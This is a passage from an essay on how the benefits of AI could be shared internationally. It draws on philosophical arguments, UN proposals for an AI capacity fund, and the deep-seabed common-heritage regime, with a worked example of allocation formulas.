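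Nagel's argument doesn't affect the argument from present contributions, because people can owe something to those who helped them without living in the same state. But the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni would limit the argument from contributions, because he holds that egalitarian duties arise from reciprocity only among people who together keep a state running. In *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism*, Heaney (2016) accepts that these duties arise from reciprocity but denies that reciprocity stops at the border. The supply of chips and data seems to support Heaney, since a data labeller in Nairobi did more for OpenAI than most people in Ohio. But under this argument the company owes people according to what they contributed, so it may owe the labeller's neighbour nothing.

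### No exclusive benefit, and no amount

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that people who took risks or worked hard may deserve more than others, but they reject the idea that inventors or owners may keep all the benefit. They argue that a property right imposes a duty on everyone else to keep away from the thing, so anyone who claims exclusive ownership has to explain how one person's act of inventing could bind eight billion others. Nozick's point about the new cure is a fair reply for the invention itself, but less so for a patent, which also stops a second inventor who reaches the same idea independently.

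They set no amount. How much a company owes depends on how much good the technology can do, how badly off people are, who contributed what and whether governments are doing their part. Other moral reasons can also outweigh their conclusion. But they do say that, in a world like the present one, everybody should receive something significant.

They also don't insist on any particular method. A company or government might give the technology away, subsidise it, sell it cheaply or pay out money through something like the Windfall Trust. This flexibility could suit their employer, Google, which already offers some of its AI free and might say that it has done its share. But they doubt that markets alone will be enough, and they deny that an offer counts if people can't use it.

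Suppose the farmer's cooperative gets a free app that identifies diseases in maize, and it saves her $5 a year. If she had received nothing, she could say that the AI companies and governments had failed her, at least if one of the five arguments applies to her. With the app, she would have to show that $5 is too little, and the paper gives neither her nor the companies a way to settle that. She is in the same position as the bank's creditors before anyone had chosen a rule, but without a liquidator.

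## Sharing AI benefits between countries and the seabed precedent

Governments could sign a treaty that sets the farmer's share and names someone to pay it, much as a liquidator pays creditors. A treaty of roughly this kind has been in force for deep-seabed minerals since 1994, but countries have not yet received any mining revenue under it. No such treaty exists for AI, but *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes what countries could share under one: the inputs for building AI, the use of finished models, or money.

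### Inputs, access and money

| What countries share | Who gives | Who receives | Likely conditions | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power, data, skills and training methods | States, international bodies, philanthropists, cloud companies | Developers, universities and governments in poorer countries | Approved uses, sometimes with monitoring | A recipient builds a dangerous model, or joins a race to build one |
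| Access to models | AI companies, perhaps with government subsidies | Individual users, firms and public services | The company's rules on use | People use the model for cyberattacks or weapons |
| Money | AI companies, governments or a global fund | States or individuals | None, or agreed targets | Little direct risk, although a government could buy chips with it |

A recipient can use computing power to train models, adapt them or run them. A donor can provide it by shipping chips or paying for time on cloud computers. Cloud time is safer for the donor, who can check what kind of work the computers are doing and cut off anyone who seems to be training a dangerous model. But the recipient can't rely on it as much, because the donor can cut off access. Computing power is of little use without people who know how to use it. Dennis and colleagues report that only about a fifth of the AI researchers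 who trained in India were still there in 2022.

Access to a finished model saves the recipient the cost of building one, but using it can still be expensive. In early 2025, a software developer's moderate use of one of Anthropic's models cost about $18 a month, or 17% of monthly output per person in Ethiopia. Companies could charge less in poor countries, or governments could subsidise the price. A company could also publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone could run it. But nobody could then withdraw the model if it turned out to help people make weapons.

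According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, models work less well in many languages with little training data, and users can bypass safety protections more easily in some of them. A country whose people speak such a language might therefore get less benefit and more risk from access than an English-speaking country.

Money is the most flexible of the three, because a country can spend it on what it needs most, such as clinics rather than chips. It is also the easiest to share safely, since a government that refuses to share a model for security reasons could still share some of the revenue from it. The obstacle is mostly political. In 2023, only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

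Dennis and colleagues also consider the objection that none of this is necessary because the market is already spreading AI. The price of a given level of capability has been falling, and people in most countries can download good models for free. This is a fair reason not to subsidise things that will soon be cheap anyway. But cheap models don't help the third of the world's people without reliable internet access, and they don't give anyone a share of the profits.

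### The UN's proposed fund

The idea of an international body to spread AI is older than the current UN plans. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would buy or build advanced systems and supply them to people whom AI companies neglect. In September 2024, an advisory body to UN Secretary-General António Guterres made more modest proposals. According to a UN press release, they included a scientific panel, a global dialogue on governance, a network for building skills and a global fund. The fund would "put a floor under the AI divide" by giving every country a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models.

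Member states then asked Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options". He produced a report, and the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* now marks the request as completed. The report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), proposes a fund with initial commitments of $1 billion to $3 billion. The fund would start with countries that have almost no AI capacity, most of them among the 92 that the UN classes as least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small island states. If it divided $3 billion equally among all 92, each would get about $33 million to last two to four years.

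The report suggests that large technology platforms could donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of their transactions, or 1 to 5 cents on a $100 purchase. Even at the higher rate, they would have to handle $6 trillion in transactions to raise $3 billion. Creditors could also cancel a poor country's debts if it spent the money on AI instead.

All these contributions would be voluntary, so no company or government would owe anything until it made a pledge. A proposal for AI bonds comes closest to creating a debt. It is modelled on bonds that have paid for vaccines since 2006. Donor governments make legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, and investors lend against them so that the vaccine programme gets the money at once. The donors' payments then repay the investors. A donor that defaulted would break its promise to the bond scheme, and a country waiting for vaccines would be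 in Ann's position.

Countries would have a stronger claim to the money after signing a grant than while they were only applying for one. The report recommends copying the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which releases money as recipients meet agreed targets. Under that model, a government that met its target could fairly demand the next payment.

In February 2026 Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion, which he called less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). The target is also about half the dividend Nvidia will pay this December. In July he promised recommendations on the fund soon (Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026)), and the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, called on governments to establish it (South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026)). The fund was still a proposal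 when a UN summit on AI safety ended in Barbados on 23 November. The summit's closing declaration named no donors (Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*).

The skills network has made more progress and now has 27 centres in five regions (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)). Participants in Barbados also proposed that neighbouring countries share pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to raise the $3 billion.

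### Paying a debt or buying cooperation

A rich country might share AI with poorer ones because it owes them something or because it wants something from them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions both reasons. Everyone bears some risk from AI development, so perhaps everyone should share the benefits. But many international agreements are deals. Under the Nagoya Protocol, for example, countries are paid for access to their plants and other genetic resources.

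Risk can create debts. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, thinks an AI lab should pay if its agent hacks a bank in her country, and that seems right. The payment would be restitution for a particular loss. A risk that never leads to harm is much harder to price. If people are owed money for bearing such a risk, unprofitable AI companies would owe it too, since they also impose the risk.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that offering AI technology could persuade countries that aren't leaders in AI to sign a safety treaty. Dennis and colleagues compare such an offer with Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

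Suppose the United States promises Kenya $50 million of cloud computing a year if Kenya inspects every large data centre on its territory. Once Kenya has done the inspections, it has an ordinary claim to the computing. But a country with no data centres, valuable minerals or diplomatic influence has little to offer in such a deal, so the poorest countries might get the least.

A powerful state could also use sharing to put pressure on others. It could restrict exports of a technology that the market would have spread anyway, then offer to lift the restrictions in return for concessions. Or it could let another country's hospitals depend on its models, then threaten to withdraw access. Mottley wants buyers to have some of this power, and says a government should be able to switch off an AI system it has bought.

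If sharing is a debt, the debtor has less freedom to set conditions. A government that owed Kenya a share couldn't withhold it to punish Kenya for voting with China at the UN. It could still refuse to hand over a model that terrorists might steal, but it would then owe Kenya something of similar value, most obviously money.

### The common heritage of mankind

Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered with potato-sized lumps of rock, called nodules, that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, warned that the few countries with the technology to collect such minerals would take them for themselves. Three years later the UN General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and its resources, the common heritage of mankind. No country voted against the declaration, and the United States voted for it.

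The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, made this principle binding on the countries that join. Under the Convention, no state may claim the deep seabed, and all rights in its minerals belong to mankind as a whole. The International Seabed Authority, an organisation in Jamaica with about 170 members, acts on mankind's behalf and decides who may mine.

Article 140 requires the Authority to provide for the equitable sharing of financial and other economic benefits from mining. The Authority must give particular consideration to developing countries and to peoples who have not gained full independence. In Aquinas's terms, the minerals are a common stock and the Authority is their distributor.

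The Convention originally required mining companies to make their technology available, on fair commercial terms, to a mining enterprise run by the Authority. Rich countries objected, and a 1994 agreement removed this requirement but kept the duty to share revenue. Governments that want AI companies to hand over their methods can expect at least as much resistance, since those methods are worth far more than nodule-collecting equipment.

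### Three countries and $100 million

The Convention doesn't define an equitable share. The Authority's finance committee has studied formulas that start from each country's population and then give extra weight to poorer countries. A simplified version works like this:

weight = population ÷ (income per person)ⁿ

Each country's share is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The number n sets how much the formula favours the poor. If n is 0, everyone counts equally regardless of income. If n is 1, a person in a country with a quarter of another country's income counts four times as much as a person in that other country.

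Suppose three countries divide $100 million. The poor one has 20 million people with an average income of $2,000, the middle one has 40 million with $8,000, and the rich one has 40 million with $32,000. If n is ½ and income is measured in units of $2,000, the weights are 20 ÷ 1, 40 ÷ 2 and 40 ÷ 4, or 20, 20 and 10.

| Rule | Poor country | Middle country | Rich country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for each state | $33.3 million | $33.3 million | $33.3 million |
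| By population (n = 0) | $20 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Moderate weight for poverty (n = ½) | $40 million | $40 million | $20 million |
| Strong weight for poverty (n = 1) | $61.5 million | $30.8 million | $7.7 million |

The poor country could receive from $20 million to $61.5 million depending on the rule, and there is a case for each. Equal shares for each state would suit small countries best. The strong weighting fits Article 140's emphasis on developing countries, but the rich country could complain that a common heritage belongs to its people too. Dennis and colleagues raise the same choice for AI proceeds, which countries could divide equally, by population or with more for the least developed.

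The members of the Authority have not yet agreed on a rule. Its 36-member Council must recommend one by consensus, so a single Council member can block it. The finance committee has also considered putting the money into a fund for things that benefit everyone, such as ocean research, instead of paying individual states.

So far the Authority has had no mining revenue to divide. It has signed about 30 exploration contracts, but nobody has started commercial mining on the deep seabed. Developing countries have received some training, which the exploration companies must provide, and some support for marine research. The Convention also requires countries to pay, through the Authority, up to 7% of the value of any oil or minerals they extract from their continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore. No country has yet had to pay this.

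### The United States and seabed mining

The United States has never joined the Convention. It regards deep-sea mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, and says the Authority's rules bind only members. Under a 1980 law, the US government licenses American companies to mine the deep seabed but disclaims sovereignty over it.

That law originally taxed seabed minerals at 0.75% of their value. The money was to go into a trust fund to pay America's contributions under a future treaty on sharing revenue from seabed mining. The tax expired in 1990, before anyone had mined anything, and the United States never joined the treaty.

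In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed licensing and to report on whether an international system for sharing the benefits was feasible. Five days later the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for a permit to mine nodules in the Pacific. In January 2026 the US ocean agency, NOAA, finalised rules that let a company apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together.

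The Authority and many of its members say that mining under an American permit alone would be illegal, because the common heritage principle now binds every country by custom. The United States replies that it rejected the treaty's mining rules from the start, and a country that consistently objected to a custom is generally not bound by it. Its 1970 vote for the principle weakens this reply somewhat. But Congress wrote into the 1980 law that the United States had supported the principle expecting a treaty to define it, which is different from accepting the terms other countries later chose.

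Nobody can make the United States pay a share to the Authority. But other countries can make it harder to profit from mining without paying, because the Convention forbids its members to recognise rights over minerals that anyone takes outside its rules. The Metals Company has planned to process nodules in Japan, which is a member. Countries could use access to their markets similarly for AI. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argues that market access should depend on accepting a set of AI security principles, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The European Union could probably make sharing revenue a similar condition, but Kenya would find it hard to do so alone.

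### Why AI is different from the seabed

The UN declared the seabed the common heritage of mankind before anyone had mined it, so no company had to give up a mine. AI companies already own their models, chips and data centres, so a treaty that declared these common heritage would meet the same objections about taking property as Sanders's bill.

Even on the seabed, a company that mines under the Authority's rules owns its ships, its machines and the minerals it brings up. It pays for using something that belongs to everyone. The equivalent for AI would be a charge for using a common resource, most obviously human knowledge. Inspectors can weigh nodules and look up the price of nickel, but there is no comparable way to measure how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from human knowledge. Mining also leaves fewer nodules for everyone else, because they take millions of years to form, whereas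 training a model doesn't use up knowledge.

The South Centre wants countries to treat training data as a "sovereign resource", control how others use their national data, and benefit fairly from that use. This is closer to the Nagoya Protocol than to the law of the sea, since Kenya, for example, would own Kenyan data and sell access to it. Kenya could have an ordinary claim to payment, but countries that produce little data would get little. Kenya's government would also be selling what Kenyans wrote, and some Kenyans might reasonably object that their writing was theirs to sell.

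The seabed is a better model for things that nobody owns yet. The 1970 declaration was easy to accept partly because nobody knew who would profit from mining, and the Windfall Clause relies on the same uncertainty. Countries could agree now on how to share some future revenue from AI, such as revenue from data centres in space or on the high seas. But the seabed's record suggests that countries can wait decades for benefits even after they have declared common ownership, set up a body to distribute the proceeds and accepted a duty to share.

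The Authority at least gives poor countries a say in how to divide the money. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN finding that 118 countries took part in none of seven major recent AI governance initiatives, while the G7 countries took part in all of them. If the G7 chose the formula, other countries would have good reason to doubt that it was fair.

### Whether a state must pass its share on

The poor country in the example would receive $61.5 million, or about $3 per person, and the Convention doesn't require that the money reach its people. It vests the minerals in mankind but leaves states to act for mankind and divide the benefits.

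*The Vatican's Lessons for AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek, 2025) quotes two UN General Assembly declarations, one on sharing between countries and one on sharing within them. The first, from 1969, calls for the equitable sharing of scientific and technological advances between developed and developing countries. The second, from 1975, says that states shall ensure that science and technology meet the needs of "all sectors of the population". Neither is a treaty, but together they describe what seems to be the right view. If a government receives money because its people have a claim to it, it holds the money for them and may not treat it as its own. It can still build clinics instead of sending everyone $3, as Norway does with its oil money.

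If a country receives the money as payment under a bargain, its government's duty to share it with citizens is less direct. Kenya would have earned its $50 million of computing by carrying out inspections, and no individual Kenyan would have a prior claim to it. But the computing would become public property once it arrived, so the government would still owe its citizens a fair division.

Governments don't always meet their obligations to their citizens. Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people, saved part of its income from phosphate mining in a trust that held more than a billion Australian dollars around 1990. It had lost most of that money by the early 2000s through bad investments and heavy borrowing. Nauru now sponsors a subsidiary of The Metals Company that holds exploration rights in an area the Authority had reserved for developing countries. Any benefit to the islanders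 will depend on their government's terms with the company and on what it does with the money.

An international court could do little for them. Under the Convention, a member state that thinks the Authority has broken the rules can take it to a special chamber of the sea tribunal in Hamburg, but the chamber may not substitute its judgement for the Authority's. Kenya could therefore object if the Authority left it out altogether, but it couldn't ask the judges to choose the formula that gives the most weight to poverty. A Kenyan citizen couldn't bring a case about the division.

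The farmer would have a stronger claim in Kenya. Its 2010 constitution gives everyone rights to health care, food and education, and lets people defend them in court. It also bars judges from overturning a decision about how to use public resources merely because they would have decided differently. She might win an order against a government that spent nothing on clinics in her district, but probably not one for her share of an international payment.

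Donors can pressure a government too. A fund that pays in instalments can withhold the next one if officials steal the last, but this also keeps the money from the farmer. Dennis and colleagues discuss sending cash directly to individuals, which would bypass the officials. They note the legitimate objection that outsiders would then be allocating resources inside another country, and the objection gets stronger as the amount grows.

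A treaty could avoid part of this problem by naming the residents as the owners of the money and the state as their trustee. It could require the state to publish its accounts and give residents the right to sue in their own courts. The government could still propose spending the money on clinics, but it would have to show that it was acting for the residents. If the treaty also set an equal cash payment for each resident, the farmer could sue in a Kenyan court for a specific amount if the government kept hers.
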